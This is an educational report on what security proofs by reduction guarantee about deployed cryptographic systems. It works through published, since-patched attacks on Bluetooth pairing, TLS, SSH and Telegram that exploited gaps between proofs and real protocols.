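# Provable security in cryptography: judging what a security proof guarantees about a deployed system

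## What a security proof by reduction consists of

A security proof in cryptography is a mathematical argument that anyone who could break a scheme, in a precisely stated sense, could also solve a problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve. Cryptographers call this approach provable security. It dates from the early 1980s. Rogaway (2016) estimates in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that roughly half of all academic work in the field followed it by 2016.

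A security proof by reduction ends in a theorem about a scheme on paper, an attacker with a fixed list of abilities, and an assumption that nobody has proved. How useful the theorem is to people using a messaging app, a payment terminal or a browser connection depends on how closely the paper version matches the real system. By the end, the reader should be able to compare a published proof with a deployed system and judge which attacks the proof rules out, up to what scale of use, and on what conditions.

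This report refers to five cryptographic tools throughout. A block cipher uses a key to reversibly scramble fixed-size blocks of data; the most familiar one, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), works on 128-bit blocks. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint without a key, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a shared secret key, so that the other holder of the key can detect a forgery. A digital signature also lets others detect forgeries, but the signer creates it with a private key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A key exchange lets two parties agree over an open line on a secret key that an eavesdropper cannot compute.

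A scheme built from secure tools can still be insecure. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, gives the example of electronic codebook mode, which cuts a message into blocks and runs the block cipher on each one separately. Equal plaintext blocks produce equal ciphertext blocks, so patterns in the message remain visible however strong the cipher is. A proof by reduction rules out such failures, within the terms of the theorem, by showing that any weakness in the scheme implies a weakness in the underlying tool.

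### An encryption scheme and its game

The example starts from the one-time pad. Sender and receiver share a random string of bits, the pad, which is as long as the message. The sender transmits the XOR of the message and the pad, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. XORing the ciphertext with the pad recovers the message. An eavesdropper learns nothing from one ciphertext, because every message of that length is equally consistent with it. Reusing the pad breaks this secrecy, because XORing two ciphertexts that share a pad cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the two messages.

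Suppose the two parties share an enormous table of pads instead. The sender picks an entry at random, announces its number and uses that entry for one message. As LibreTexts' *CPA Secure Encryption Based On PRFs* puts the idea, knowing the number does not help an eavesdropper who has never seen the table. Nobody can store a table with 2^128 entries, so a pseudorandom function takes its place. This is a function F with a short secret key k, whose outputs look like entries of a random table to anyone without the key. To encrypt a 128-bit message m, the sender picks a fresh random 128-bit string r and sends

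(r, F_k(r) XOR m).

The receiver, who also holds k, computes F_k(r) and XORs it away.

Whether this is secure has no answer until someone states what the attacker gets and what counts as winning. Cryptographers do so with a security game. The one used here is the left-or-right game of Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*:

1. A referee picks a random key k and tosses a coin for a secret bit b.
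2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m0 and m1. An encryption oracle, meaning a service in the game that answers the attacker's requests, returns an encryption of m0 if b is 0 and of m1 if b is 1. The attacker may do this q times, choosing each pair in the light of the earlier answers.
3. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker can be any algorithm that stays within a limit on its running time and on q. The game deliberately favors the attacker by letting it choose the messages, which an eavesdropper on a real connection can seldom do. An attacker that cannot tell apart the encryptions of two texts it wrote itself is unlikely to succeed with texts it has never seen.

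Blind guessing wins half the time, so the measure of success has to discount luck. The advantage of an attacker A is

Adv_enc(A) = Pr[A guesses 1 when b = 1] − Pr[A guesses 1 when b = 0].

It is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

The assumption about F is defined by its own game. A distinguisher D gets an oracle that is either F_k, for a random key k, or a truly random function R, the giant table described earlier. D queries the oracle at points of its choice and outputs 1 to guess that the oracle is F_k. Its advantage Adv_prf(D) is the probability that it outputs 1 when the oracle is F_k, minus the probability that it outputs 1 when the oracle is R. The hardness assumption is that every distinguisher with feasible resources has a very small advantage.

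Nobody has proved any function F to be pseudorandom. Such a proof would imply that P differs from NP, which was still publicly an open question when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported on it in late November 2026 in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Hardness assumptions can also turn out weaker than people thought. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

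### The reduction

Bellare describes a reduction as a wrapper, code that goes around any program that breaks the scheme and turns it into a program that breaks the underlying tool. For the example, the proof has two steps. It first treats F as truly random, then accounts for the difference between F and a truly random function. Trevisan (2009) proves the same scheme secure in the same order in *Notes for Lecture 5*.

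If the sender uses the random table R in place of F_k, every message gets a fresh, uniformly random pad as long as all the strings r are different. The ciphertexts then have the same distribution whether b is 0 or 1, and the attacker can do no better than guess at random. Only a repeated r can help the attacker. The sender picks r without looking at the message, so the chance of a repeat is the same for both values of b, and the attacker's advantage is at most that chance. Among q encryptions there are q(q−1)/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 2^-128, so the advantage against the random table is at most q(q−1)/2^129.

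The reduction uses an attacker A on the encryption scheme with F to build a distinguisher D. D tosses a coin to choose b and runs A. Whenever A submits a pair (m0, m1), D picks a random r, asks its oracle for the value at r, XORs that value with m0 or m1 according to b, and gives A the result. If A guesses b correctly, D outputs 1, guessing that its oracle is F. Otherwise, D outputs 0.

When the oracle is F_k, A is playing exactly the game against the real scheme, and it is right with probability 1/2 + Adv_enc(A)/2. When the oracle is R, A is playing against the random table, and it is right with probability at most 1/2 + q(q−1)/2^130. The difference between these two probabilities is D's advantage or less. Rearranging gives the security bound:

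Adv_enc(A) ≤ 2 · Adv_prf(D) + q(q−1)/2^129.

D makes q queries and runs for about as long as A does. If no feasible distinguisher has a noticeable advantage against F, then no feasible attacker's advantage against the encryption scheme is noticeably larger than the second term. The argument doesn't depend on how A works, so it also covers methods of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

With 2^48 messages there are about 2^95 pairs, so the second term is about 2^-33, or one chance in 8.6 billion that some r repeats. Bellare and colleagues describe an attack that achieves this advantage. The attacker submits the same left message every time and a different right message every time, and waits for r to repeat. If the two ciphertexts with the same r are identical, the oracle has been encrypting the left messages. If r never repeats, the attacker guesses at random. The attack's advantage equals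 the chance of a repeat, so removing the term requires changing the scheme, not improving the proof. If the sender uses a counter in place of the random r, repeats cannot happen until the counter runs out, and Bellare and colleagues prove a bound of 2 · Adv_prf(D) with no second term.

The 2^-33 depends on how advantage is defined, and other common definitions give different numbers for the same scheme. Trevisan lets the attacker collect encryptions of messages it chooses but tests it on a single challenge ciphertext. Only a collision with that ciphertext then matters, so the term for 2^48 messages drops to 2^-80. The 2^-33 bounds the chance that any two of the messages share a pad, while the 2^-80 bounds the chance that one particular message shares its pad with another. Moving from a single challenge to q of them can multiply the advantage by q, which brings 2^-80 back to about 2^-32. Some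 authors also define advantage as how far the probability of a correct guess exceeds one half, which halves the whole bound and removes the factor 2 in front of Adv_prf(D). Anyone comparing two published bounds has to check first which definition each one uses.

If F is AES, the bound needs one more correction, because a block cipher never maps two inputs to the same output under one key, whereas a random function sometimes does. Bellare and colleagues bound the advantage a distinguisher can gain from this difference by q²/2^129. This term enters the total twice, so the total for 2^48 messages rises from 2^-33 to about three times that, plus twice the advantage of the best feasible attack on AES.

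### Unlimited attackers, limited attackers and actual numbers

The bound in the random-table step depends only on the number of queries, so an attacker with unlimited computing power would do no better. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, calls this the information-theoretic setting, as opposed to the computational one, where the proof also limits the attacker's running time and relies on a problem that is hard to solve. The step that brings in F must be computational, because an attacker with unlimited time could try all 2^128 keys and keep the one that fits the ciphertexts. MIT's course notes *Symmetric Encryption* (2026) explain more generally that every ciphertext carries some information about the key, so no scheme can stay perfectly secret over unlimited messages with one key of fixed length. The one-time pad avoids this limit only by using as much fresh key as there is message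 to encrypt.

Computational statements can be asymptotic or concrete. In the asymptotic form, the key length n is a variable, the attacker may run for any time polynomial in n, and the advantage must be negligible, which means that for every constant c it eventually falls below 1/n^c as n grows. The asymptotic theorem for the example states that if F is pseudorandom, the scheme is secure against an attacker who chooses the messages. An engineer cannot use this theorem to determine whether 128 bits are enough for 2^48 messages. The concrete form keeps the formula, so the engineer can put the numbers in. Only this form shows a reduction's tightness, which is how much strength the reduction loses between the hard problem and the scheme.

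The asymptotic form came first, in Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982). Public-key encryption at the time applied a function to the message that was easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Goldwasser and Micali objected that such a function may hide the message as a whole and still reveal part of it. In a card game over the telephone, revealing even the suit of a card would spoil the game. They required that an attacker who sees the ciphertext be unable to guess any easily computed yes-or-no property of the message noticeably better than someone who has not seen it, and they called the excess probability the attacker's advantage. To meet this definition, they made encryption random, so that one message has many possible ciphertexts. They proved their scheme secure on the assumption that it is hard to decide whether a number is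 a square modulo a large composite whose factors are unknown.

For about a decade this work had little to do with the cryptography that people used, which relied on block ciphers. A block cipher has a fixed size, so its key length cannot grow and "polynomial time" has no meaning for it. Rogaway recalls that he and Mihir Bellare, then colleagues at IBM, at first thought this made a proof about block ciphers impossible. They then assigned each attacker a number, its advantage, and proved inequalities between these numbers instead of seeking a yes-or-no answer. With Joe Kilian they applied this method in 1994 to CBC-MAC, a widely standardized message authentication code that chains block cipher calls together. For CBC-MAC with AES, an attacker who sees tags on a billion messages of one kilobyte each can forge a new one with probability at most 2^-55 above the insecurity of AES. Bellare and Rogaway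 called the programme practice-oriented provable security, and most proofs about deployed symmetric encryption now take its form.

### The parts of a claim

Koblitz and Menezes have long criticized how cryptographers use the word "proof", which makes their breakdown of a security claim a good checklist. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) lists four components and adds a fifth that, in their view, should follow.

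1. The protocol description covers every phase, including how the parties choose parameters, generate keys and check what they receive. In the example, k and r are uniformly random and m has exactly 128 bits. A program that draws r from a poor random number generator is running some other scheme.
2. The definitions fix the attacker's goal, its means of interacting with the protocol and its computing resources. Here they amount to the left-or-right game, with limits on time and on q.
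3. The assumptions are the statements that the proof takes for granted. The example has one, that F is pseudorandom. Other proofs assume that factoring is hard, or treat a hash function as a perfectly random one.
4. The proof shows that an attacker who reaches the goal would make one of the assumptions false. In the example it consists of the distinguisher D and the few lines of probability around it.
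5. The interpretation turns the theorem into a guarantee for the people who will rely on it, without promising more than the theorem does. For the example it might run: someone who can choose what the sender encrypts, for up to 2^48 messages under one key, gains at most about 2^-33 in telling the messages apart, plus twice what the same effort would achieve against F. The guarantee lapses if the attacker can also tamper. Flipping a bit in the second half of a ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, the receiver has no means of noticing, and an attacker with access to a decryption oracle can use this to win the game every time.

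## Comparing the protocol in the proof with the protocol in use

The encryption scheme in the example fits on one line. Real standards are much longer. Fischlin and Sanina, in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, put version 5.2 of the Bluetooth standard at more than 3,000 pages, so cryptographers write a shorter description of the protocol and prove the theorem about that. Bhargavan, in *Attacking Real-World Security Protocols using Legacy Crypto*, calls mismatches between such a description and the real protocol modelling gaps, and separates them from implementation gaps, where deployed code departs from its specification. A modelling gap can leave a protocol open to attack even when the code follows the specification exactly.

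An assessor first has to find out what the real protocol is, which can take months, according to Albrecht and Paterson in *Analysing Cryptography in the Wild*. They read white papers, documentation and source code, and sometimes reconstruct the source from compiled programs, before writing the cryptographic core as pseudocode. Programs for the same service may also implement the protocol differently. Three official apps for the messaging service Telegram made slightly different checks before accepting a message, with different consequences for security, so no single description could match all three.

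The assessor then compares the two descriptions message by message. They must match in the exact bytes sent, including padding and encodings, and in which of those bytes enter each hash, tag or signature. They must also match in what the receiver checks before using a value, and in what an outsider can observe when a check fails.

Missing checks are easy to overlook because a proof can unintentionally assume that they were done. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of a protocol step that reads "Bob sends Alice a group element", meaning a member of the set of numbers or points that the protocol calculates with. On a real network, Alice receives bytes that anyone could have sent, and she has to test them to know that they encode such an element. An ISO standard for anonymous hardware authentication omitted a test that certain values were not the group's equivalent of zero, so anyone could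 produce signatures that appeared to come from a trusted chip. When Hugo Krawczyk redesigned a key exchange called MQV, he dropped a check on public keys that seemed unnecessary for the new proof. The proof had flaws, and some versions of the redesigned protocol were vulnerable to the attack that the check was meant to prevent.

### Bluetooth pairing

Pairing gives two Bluetooth devices a shared key. In numeric comparison mode, both devices display a six-digit number and the owner confirms that the numbers match. The designers meant to give an attacker who alters messages between the devices only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

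The key exchange uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. A fixed rule adds any two points to give another. Alice's device picks a secret number s and sends A = sP, the sum of s copies of a public point P. Bob's device picks t and sends B = tP. Alice's device computes sB and Bob's computes tA. Both results equal stP, and the x-coordinate of that point is the shared secret.

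An attacker in the middle could still run a separate exchange with each side. To expose this, the devices also exchange random numbers, and each computes its six digits by hashing those numbers with the x-coordinates of A and B. If the attacker has substituted its own points, the two devices will almost certainly show different digits.

Lindell, in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, proved this mode secure in 2009, under assumptions about the cryptographic functions and without treating any hash function as perfectly random. But Lindell treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates. In the proved version the devices therefore hash A and B whole. In 2018 Biham and Neumann, in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, turned the difference into an attack:

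1. Alice's device sends A = (x1, y1) and Bob's sends B = (x2, y2). The attacker changes both y-coordinates to 0 on the way, so Bob's device receives (x1, 0) and Alice's receives (x2, 0).
2. These points are not on the Bluetooth curve. The formulas for adding points use the coefficient a but not b, so each device calculates, without any error, on a different curve that has the same a and does contain the point it received.
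3. On such a curve, adding a point with y = 0 to itself gives the "point at infinity", which acts as the group's zero. An even multiple of the point is therefore the point at infinity, and an odd multiple is the point itself.
4. Each secret number is even half the time. With probability 25% both are even, and both devices arrive at the point at infinity. All the popular implementations that Biham and Neumann tested encode it as (0, 0), so the shared secret is 0.
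5. The devices compute their six digits from x1, x2 and the random numbers, which the attacker has left alone. The displays match and the owner confirms.
6. The session keys depend only on the shared secret and on values sent in the open. The attacker computes them and can read or forge the traffic.

If either secret number is odd, the pairing fails. A more active version of the attack raises the success rate to 50%. The attacker intercepts a later confirmation message, uses it to work out which of two possible secrets the first device holds, and guesses which of two possible secrets the other device holds. However, the attacker may then have to decrypt and re-encrypt every message for the rest of the connection.

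In Lindell's version, Alice's device would hash A and (x2, 0), while Bob's would hash (x1, 0) and B. The inputs differ, so the six digits would match with a probability of only one in a million.

Checking that each received point satisfies the curve equation also stops the attack, even if the devices go on hashing only x-coordinates. An attacker could still swap in (x, −y), the only other point on the curve with the same x-coordinate, but this leaves the x-coordinate of the shared point unchanged. The standard listed this check as one of three optional precautions. According to Biham and Neumann, most manufacturers instead changed the private key at intervals, which doesn't stop this attack, and none of the implementations they tested made the check. Rejecting points with y = 0 isn't enough either, because a variant with other invalid points still succeeds 25% of the time. Manufacturers have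 since patched their products, and the Bluetooth specification has changed.

Fischlin and Sanina found further differences. Lindell assumed that devices choose a new secret number for every pairing, and used the public points to identify which two runs belong together. The standard lets devices reuse their numbers, so two devices can complete several runs with the same points and different keys. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee even basic correctness for the real protocol. Lindell also assumed that the owner's confirmation authenticates the devices' Bluetooth addresses, but the devices send these addresses unprotected and never display them. An assessor who checked only the theorem's assumptions about cryptographic functions would have missed these differences.

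### Padding in TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the successor to SSL, protects browser connections. For many years it mostly encrypted data in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode. The sender XORs each plaintext block P_i with the previous ciphertext block before applying the block cipher E under the key k:

C_i = E_k(P_i XOR C_{i−1}).

The first block has no predecessor, so an extra block called the initialization vector serves as one. To decrypt, the receiver reverses the block cipher on C_i and XORs the result with C_{i−1}. TLS 1.0, published in 1999, appended an authentication tag to each message, padded the result to a whole number of blocks and encrypted everything.

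In 2001 Krawczyk proved that tagging a message and then encrypting it in CBC mode gives authenticated encryption, which hides the message and reveals any change to it. As Koblitz and Menezes recount, Krawczyk's abstract assured readers that existing TLS implementations that encrypted this way were safe. But the proof left out the padding and assumed a fresh random initialization vector for every message, whereas TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of the previous message as the vector.

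The last byte of the padding gave the number of padding bytes before it, and each of those bytes repeated the number. In hexadecimal, a valid plaintext ended in 00, or 01 01, or 02 02 02, and so on. The receiver decrypted, checked and removed the padding, and then checked the tag. Canvel, Hiltgen, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux showed in 2003 that an attacker can recover plaintext if a padding failure looks different from a tag failure, for example because the receiver rejects it sooner. Cryptographers call this a padding oracle attack because the attacker uses the receiver as an oracle to learn whether the padding was valid.

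Suppose the last byte of a plaintext block is 61, the code for the letter "a", and the last byte of the preceding ciphertext block is 3B. The attacker has recorded the ciphertext, so they know 3B but not 61. They cut the message off after the target block and replace 3B with 3B XOR g, where g is a guess at the unknown byte. The receiver's decryption now ends in 61 XOR g.

- With the guess 41, the attacker sends 7A and the decryption ends in 20. Valid padding would need 32 more bytes of 20 before it, so the receiver reports a padding failure.
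- With the guess 61, the attacker sends 5A and the decryption ends in 00. That is valid padding, so the receiver removes it, goes on to the tag and rejects the message there.

A tag failure therefore means that the guess was right, although a longer ending such as 01 01 occasionally passes by chance. The attacker can rule this out by changing the second-to-last byte and trying again. To find the next byte, the attacker aims for the ending 01 01. Sending 5B in the last position produces the final 01, and finding the byte before it takes at most 256 guesses. Recovering a 16-byte block this way takes at most about 4,096 attempts, compared with up to 2^128 for guessing the whole block at once. TLS closes the connection after each failure and uses new keys for the next connection, so the attack needs a victim that keeps sending the same secret, such as a mail program that logs in with a password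 every few minutes.

Krawczyk's theorem still holds, because its model has no padding and a rejection therefore has only one possible cause. The designers of TLS 1.1 tried to make the real protocol behave the same way. From 2006, a receiver that found bad padding was to treat the message as having no padding and reject it when the tag failed. Processing this slightly longer message took more time, but the difference seemed too small to exploit.

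Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton included the padding in the model in 2011. They proved that, under certain assumptions, TLS 1.1 encryption meets a new definition, length-hiding authenticated encryption. One condition was uniform error reporting, which means that decryption never reveals why it failed. They warned that their results might not hold without it. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson measured the remaining timing difference and used it to recover plaintext.

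Krawczyk's other simplification concerned the initialization vector, which TLS 1.0 also handled insecurely. In Duong and Rizzo's BEAST attack of 2011, the attacker knows the next vector V in advance. To test a guess G for an earlier plaintext block P_i, the attacker gets the victim to encrypt V XOR C_{i−1} XOR G as the first block of the next message. V cancels out, so the block cipher receives G XOR C_{i−1}, and its output equals C_i exactly when the guess is right. The designers of TLS 1.3 removed CBC mode in 2018.

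Defenders of provable security can read this history as progress, because each theorem was correct, each attack used something the model had left out, and the next model included it. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson called Krawczyk's proof mathematically correct but said it could not be applied to TLS as specified. AlFardan and Paterson wrote that their attack did not contradict the 2011 theorem but limited its practical relevance. Koblitz and Menezes, less charitably, take this to mean that the 2011 results don't apply to practice.

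The defenders' reading fits the 2011 paper much better than the 2001 one. Readers of the 2011 paper knew which condition to test in a real implementation, and the later attack exploited implementations that did not meet it. Krawczyk's 2001 abstract contained no such warning. TLS users were exposed in both cases, however carefully the theorem was worded. Albrecht and Paterson describe the same pattern in the remote-login protocol SSH, including for a theorem they helped to prove. They now avoid the phrase "proof of security" because it suggests a yes-or-no answer.

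### Telegram's recorded differences

*Analysis of the Telegram Key Exchange* (Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues, 2025) lists differences between the protocol in its proofs and the protocol in use. The paper analyses how Telegram's apps agree on keys with its servers. Telegram had a reported 950 million monthly users in July 2024. It has no complete specification for the key exchange, so the researchers pieced the protocol together from the documentation, the apps' source code and the observed behaviour of the servers.

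An app first agrees on a long-term key with the server. About once a day it runs an extended version of the protocol, which produces a temporary key and binds it to the long-term one. The proved description differs from this in several ways:

| Telegram in use | Proved description |
|---|---|
| The long-term key comes from an earlier run of the protocol, and both versions use the same server public key | The two versions stand apart, and the long-term key is simply a random string |
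| The server can request many retries within a ten-minute limit, and a hash of the previous key labels each one | A counter labels the retries, up to a fixed maximum such as 32 |
| Servers have at times had several public keys, and apps can update their stored list | Each server has one public key |
| The server chooses the group for the key exchange and could vary it | The group never changes |
| Servers probably forget expired sessions | Servers remember every session |
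| Apps adjust their clocks to the server's time | All clocks agree |
| Each device holds separate keys for each data centre | Each user has one device |
| Session identifiers can change without a new key exchange | Session identifiers stay fixed |

Some of these differences matter little. A varying group should do limited harm as long as the apps check the parameters they receive, as Telegram's rules require. The difference in the first row is more serious because every user goes through the sequence that the theorems don't cover. Albrecht and colleagues call it the main limitation of their proof and leave it to future work. They added a limit on retries because they needed one to get a meaningful bound, and they argue that Telegram could easily adopt it.

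The comparison also exposed a flaw. The message that binds a temporary key to the long-term one contains an expiry time. Telegram's servers checked that two copies of this time matched, but not that the time was still in the future. An attacker who had obtained an old temporary key and recorded its binding message could run a new key exchange and search for a key with the same 64-bit identifier as the old one. The search takes about 2^64 hash computations, which a well-funded organization could conceivably perform. Replaying the old binding message would then make the server accept the attacker as the victim. Telegram added the missing check after Albrecht and colleagues reported the problem. The proved description includes this check, so the theorem about client authentication describes the servers as they behave after the fix.

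Some entries remain guesses, because outsiders can't see how Telegram's servers manage sessions. The proof also relies on the server rejecting any binding message with a nonzero value in a certain header field, and Albrecht and colleagues say the real server may not do this. Telegram would have to confirm that its servers make this check before anyone could apply the client-authentication theorem to the running service.

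## Checking what the attacker may do and what counts as a break

A theorem can model the real protocol exactly and still fail to rule out an attack if its security game gives the attacker too few abilities or counts too few outcomes as a break. An assessor can list the actions the game permits and the outcomes it counts as a break, then compare both lists with the deployment.

The left-or-right game models a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker may have messages of its choice encrypted. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker may also send ciphertexts to a decryption oracle and see the results. It may send any ciphertext except those the encryption oracle returned, since decrypting those would reveal whether the left or right messages were encrypted. The example scheme withstands chosen-plaintext attacks but not chosen-ciphertext attacks, because of the bit-flipping described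 earlier. Real receivers seldom reveal whole decryptions, but their error messages can serve as a weaker decryption oracle, as in the padding attack on TLS.

Key exchange needs longer lists of what the attacker may do and what counts as a break. Stebila's *Provable security of Internet cryptography protocols* (2018) describes an attacker who controls the network and can also obtain some users' long-term keys, random values, internal state or session keys. This attacker wins by telling a session key from a random string, or by making someone accept a connection when the supposed partner took no part. The game has to forbid combinations of stolen secrets that would make winning trivial, and published definitions differ in what they forbid. Koblitz and Menezes point out that the widely accepted Canetti–Krawczyk definition does not cover an attacker who steals Alice's key and uses it to pose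 as Bob to Alice. Some protocols that meet the definition are vulnerable to this attack.

To check the list of actions the attacker may take, the assessor should ask in what units data reaches each device, what the device reveals and when, and which of its stored values an outsider can influence. The units matter even for chosen-plaintext attacks. In the standard game, the attacker submits each message whole, but a smart card may encrypt a message block by block and return each ciphertext block immediately. Koblitz and Menezes recount how Joux, Martinet and Valette showed that CBC mode is insecure against an attacker who sees each ciphertext block before choosing the next plaintext block.

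### SSH packets that arrive in pieces

A packet in the remote-login protocol SSH starts with a four-byte length field and a one-byte padding length, followed by the message and random padding. The sender encrypts all of this and appends a tag computed from the plaintext and a sequence number. In the original CBC mode, the last ciphertext block of one packet is the initialization vector of the next, the same weakness that BEAST exploited in TLS. In 2002 Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre showed that this weakness made SSH insecure in theory and proved several modified versions secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. One of these versions used a fresh random initialization vector and random padding for every packet.

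In their game, the attacker submits a complete packet to the decryption oracle, which returns either the message or a single error symbol. The model has no length field. A real receiver gets a stream of bytes and needs the length field to find the end of the packet, so it must decrypt the first block before the rest has arrived and before it can check the tag.

*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) used this to recover plaintext. Suppose the attacker has recorded consecutive ciphertext blocks C_{i−1} and C_i and wants the plaintext block P_i.

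1. The attacker waits for a quiet moment and sends C_i as the first block of a new packet. The last ciphertext block before it, V, serves as the initialization vector, and the attacker has seen V too.
2. The receiver applies the block cipher in reverse, written D_k, and gets X = D_k(C_i) XOR V. It reads the first 32 bits of X as the packet length and waits for that much data.
3. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time until the receiver checks the tag and reports a failure. The amount of data sent so far reveals the length, and so the first 32 bits of X.
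4. The original plaintext was P_i = D_k(C_i) XOR C_{i−1}, which equals X XOR V XOR C_{i−1}. The attacker now knows the first 32 bits of all three values and can compute the first 32 bits of P_i.

If the receiver accepted any length, this attack would always work, after about 2^27 blocks on average. OpenSSH and its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH implementations. OpenSSH rejected lengths above 2^18 bytes and lengths that did not fit the block size. With AES, a random length passes both checks with probability about 2^-18, so the attacker recovers 32 bits with that probability and needs at most 2^14 blocks.

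OpenSSH also sent an error message when a length was out of range, but closed the connection without one when the length did not fit the block size. If no error message came, the attacker knew that the first 14 bits of the length were zero. This variant recovers 14 bits of plaintext with probability 2^-14, and the attacker can tell when it has worked.

Each failed attempt ends the connection, so the attacker can try again only if the client keeps reconnecting and sending the same secret. If it does, an attacker who picks the right moments to inject the block needs at most about 16,400 connections to recover 32 bits. In tests on an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times but never 32. They confirmed the 32-bit attack on a server that they had altered to accept more lengths.

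The version with random initialization vectors, which the 2002 paper had proved secure, would have been at least as vulnerable if OpenSSH had added it in the obvious way. The sender has to transmit each random vector, so an attacker could choose V and work through the possible lengths systematically. OpenSSH's first repair to the existing version made the two length errors look alike, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. Removing the length checks would have raised the attack's success probability to 1.

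In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010), Paterson and Watson revised the model to include the length field and a receiver that buffers ciphertext until it has a whole packet. They proved SSH secure in this model when it uses counter mode, which encrypts successive counter values and uses the results as pads. In 2016, Albrecht, Paterson and two colleagues extended the approach to newer encryption modes.

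### Deleting messages from an SSH connection

The 2002 and 2016 proofs both assumed that the two sides' sequence numbers start at zero when encryption begins. In SSH, each side counted packets from the start of the connection, including the unencrypted ones of the key exchange, and never reset the count. The server signed only selected messages of that exchange. Its signature left out optional ones such as IGNORE, which the recipient must accept and discard. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, combined these two facts:

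1. During the key exchange, the attacker sends the client an IGNORE message. The client's count of received packets is now one ahead of the server's count of sent packets.
2. The attacker deletes the server's first encrypted packet. The server has counted it and the client has not, so the counts agree again.
3. The next packet arrives with the number that the client expects, and its tag verifies. Neither side notices that a packet is missing.

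With more IGNORE messages, the attacker can delete more packets from the beginning of the connection. The attack doesn't reveal the encryption keys, but it can disable optional security features, which the first encrypted packet often announces. Deleting that packet could switch off a protection against keystroke timing analysis that OpenSSH had just introduced. The consequences were worse in AsyncSSH, a Python library, because its flaws let an attacker with an account on the same server log the victim into the attacker's account.

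In October 2023, Bäumer and colleagues scanned about 15 million servers and found that 71.6% supported a vulnerable mode. OpenSSH responded by resetting the counters when encryption begins and ending the connection if an unexpected message arrives during the first key exchange. The change takes effect only if both the client and the server support it.

Readers of the 2016 paper could hardly have spotted the assumption, because the paper omitted the pseudocode that contained it. One earlier model, in Cadé and Blanchet's 2012 analysis, did let the attacker set the sequence numbers, because their proof software could not store counters. But they analyzed only whether the server was genuine and the session key was secret, so a missing packet did not count as a break.

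In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) added the missing action to the game by letting the attacker set each side's sequence number before that side handles its first encrypted packet. The attacker wins if the receiver accepts a message that is new or out of order. They compared an attacker who sees only ciphertexts with one who also learns the plaintexts and one who chooses them. The tag covers the plaintext in encrypt-and-MAC modes and the ciphertext in encrypt-then-MAC modes.

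| SSH mode | Attacker sees ciphertexts | Attacker also learns plaintexts | Attacker chooses plaintexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | secure | secure | secure |
| CBC, encrypt-and-MAC | secure | secure | broken |
| Counter mode, encrypt-and-MAC | secure | broken | broken |
| RC4 stream cipher, encrypt-and-MAC | unproved | broken | broken |
| CBC, counter mode or RC4, encrypt-then-MAC | broken | broken | broken |
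| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | broken | broken | broken |

The encrypt-then-MAC modes fail because the tag covers the sequence number and the ciphertext, but not the cipher's position in the stream. After a deletion, the tag still verifies, but the message decrypts to garbage. In encrypt-and-MAC modes, the garbled plaintext makes tag verification fail. AES-GCM keeps its own packet counter, which the attacker cannot set. The proof for AES-GCM assumes that this counter is independent of the sequence number, and an implementation that calculated one from the other would be vulnerable.

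The word "broken" covers very different risks here. The attack on ChaCha20-Poly1305 almost always succeeds. The attack on counter mode with encrypt-and-MAC has a success probability of about 2^-32, and for CBC with encrypt-and-MAC the probability is 2^-72, which is too small to exploit. The game also counts garbage as a win for the attacker, although the receiving program will often reject it. "Secure" also has a narrow meaning. CBC with encrypt-and-MAC, the mode from which Albrecht and colleagues recovered plaintext in 2009, passes two of the three tests only because Schwenk and colleagues deliberately left confidentiality out of the game.

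### Harms that do not count as a break

The standard security definition for digital signatures dates from 1984. The attacker knows Alice's public key and may obtain her signatures on messages of its choice. It wins by producing a signature that verifies under her key on a message she never signed. The definition does not cover duplicate-signature key selection, in which an attacker takes one of Alice's signatures and creates a new key under which it also verifies.

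In the RSA signature scheme, for example, Alice's public key consists of a modulus N and an exponent e. Her signature s on a message is valid if dividing s^e by N leaves the message's hash h as the remainder. In a toy example, N = 55, e = 3, h = 13 and s = 7. The signature is valid because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. Bob wants a different key that also makes 7 a valid signature for the hash 13. He picks the primes 3 and 41, multiplies them to get N = 123, and finds that e = 9 works. Since he chose the primes, he can also compute the matching private key. With full-sized numbers, Bob cannot find the exponent by trial and error, but he can choose primes that make it easy to calculate.

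Koblitz and Menezes illustrate the harm with an online lottery in which players sign the numbers they choose. The winner claims the prize by presenting a certified public key that verifies the signature on the winning number. If Bob can create a key that verifies Alice's winning signature and get it certified before she comes forward, he can claim her prize. With RSA, this attack is possible if users choose their own exponents, but not if everyone uses the same one.

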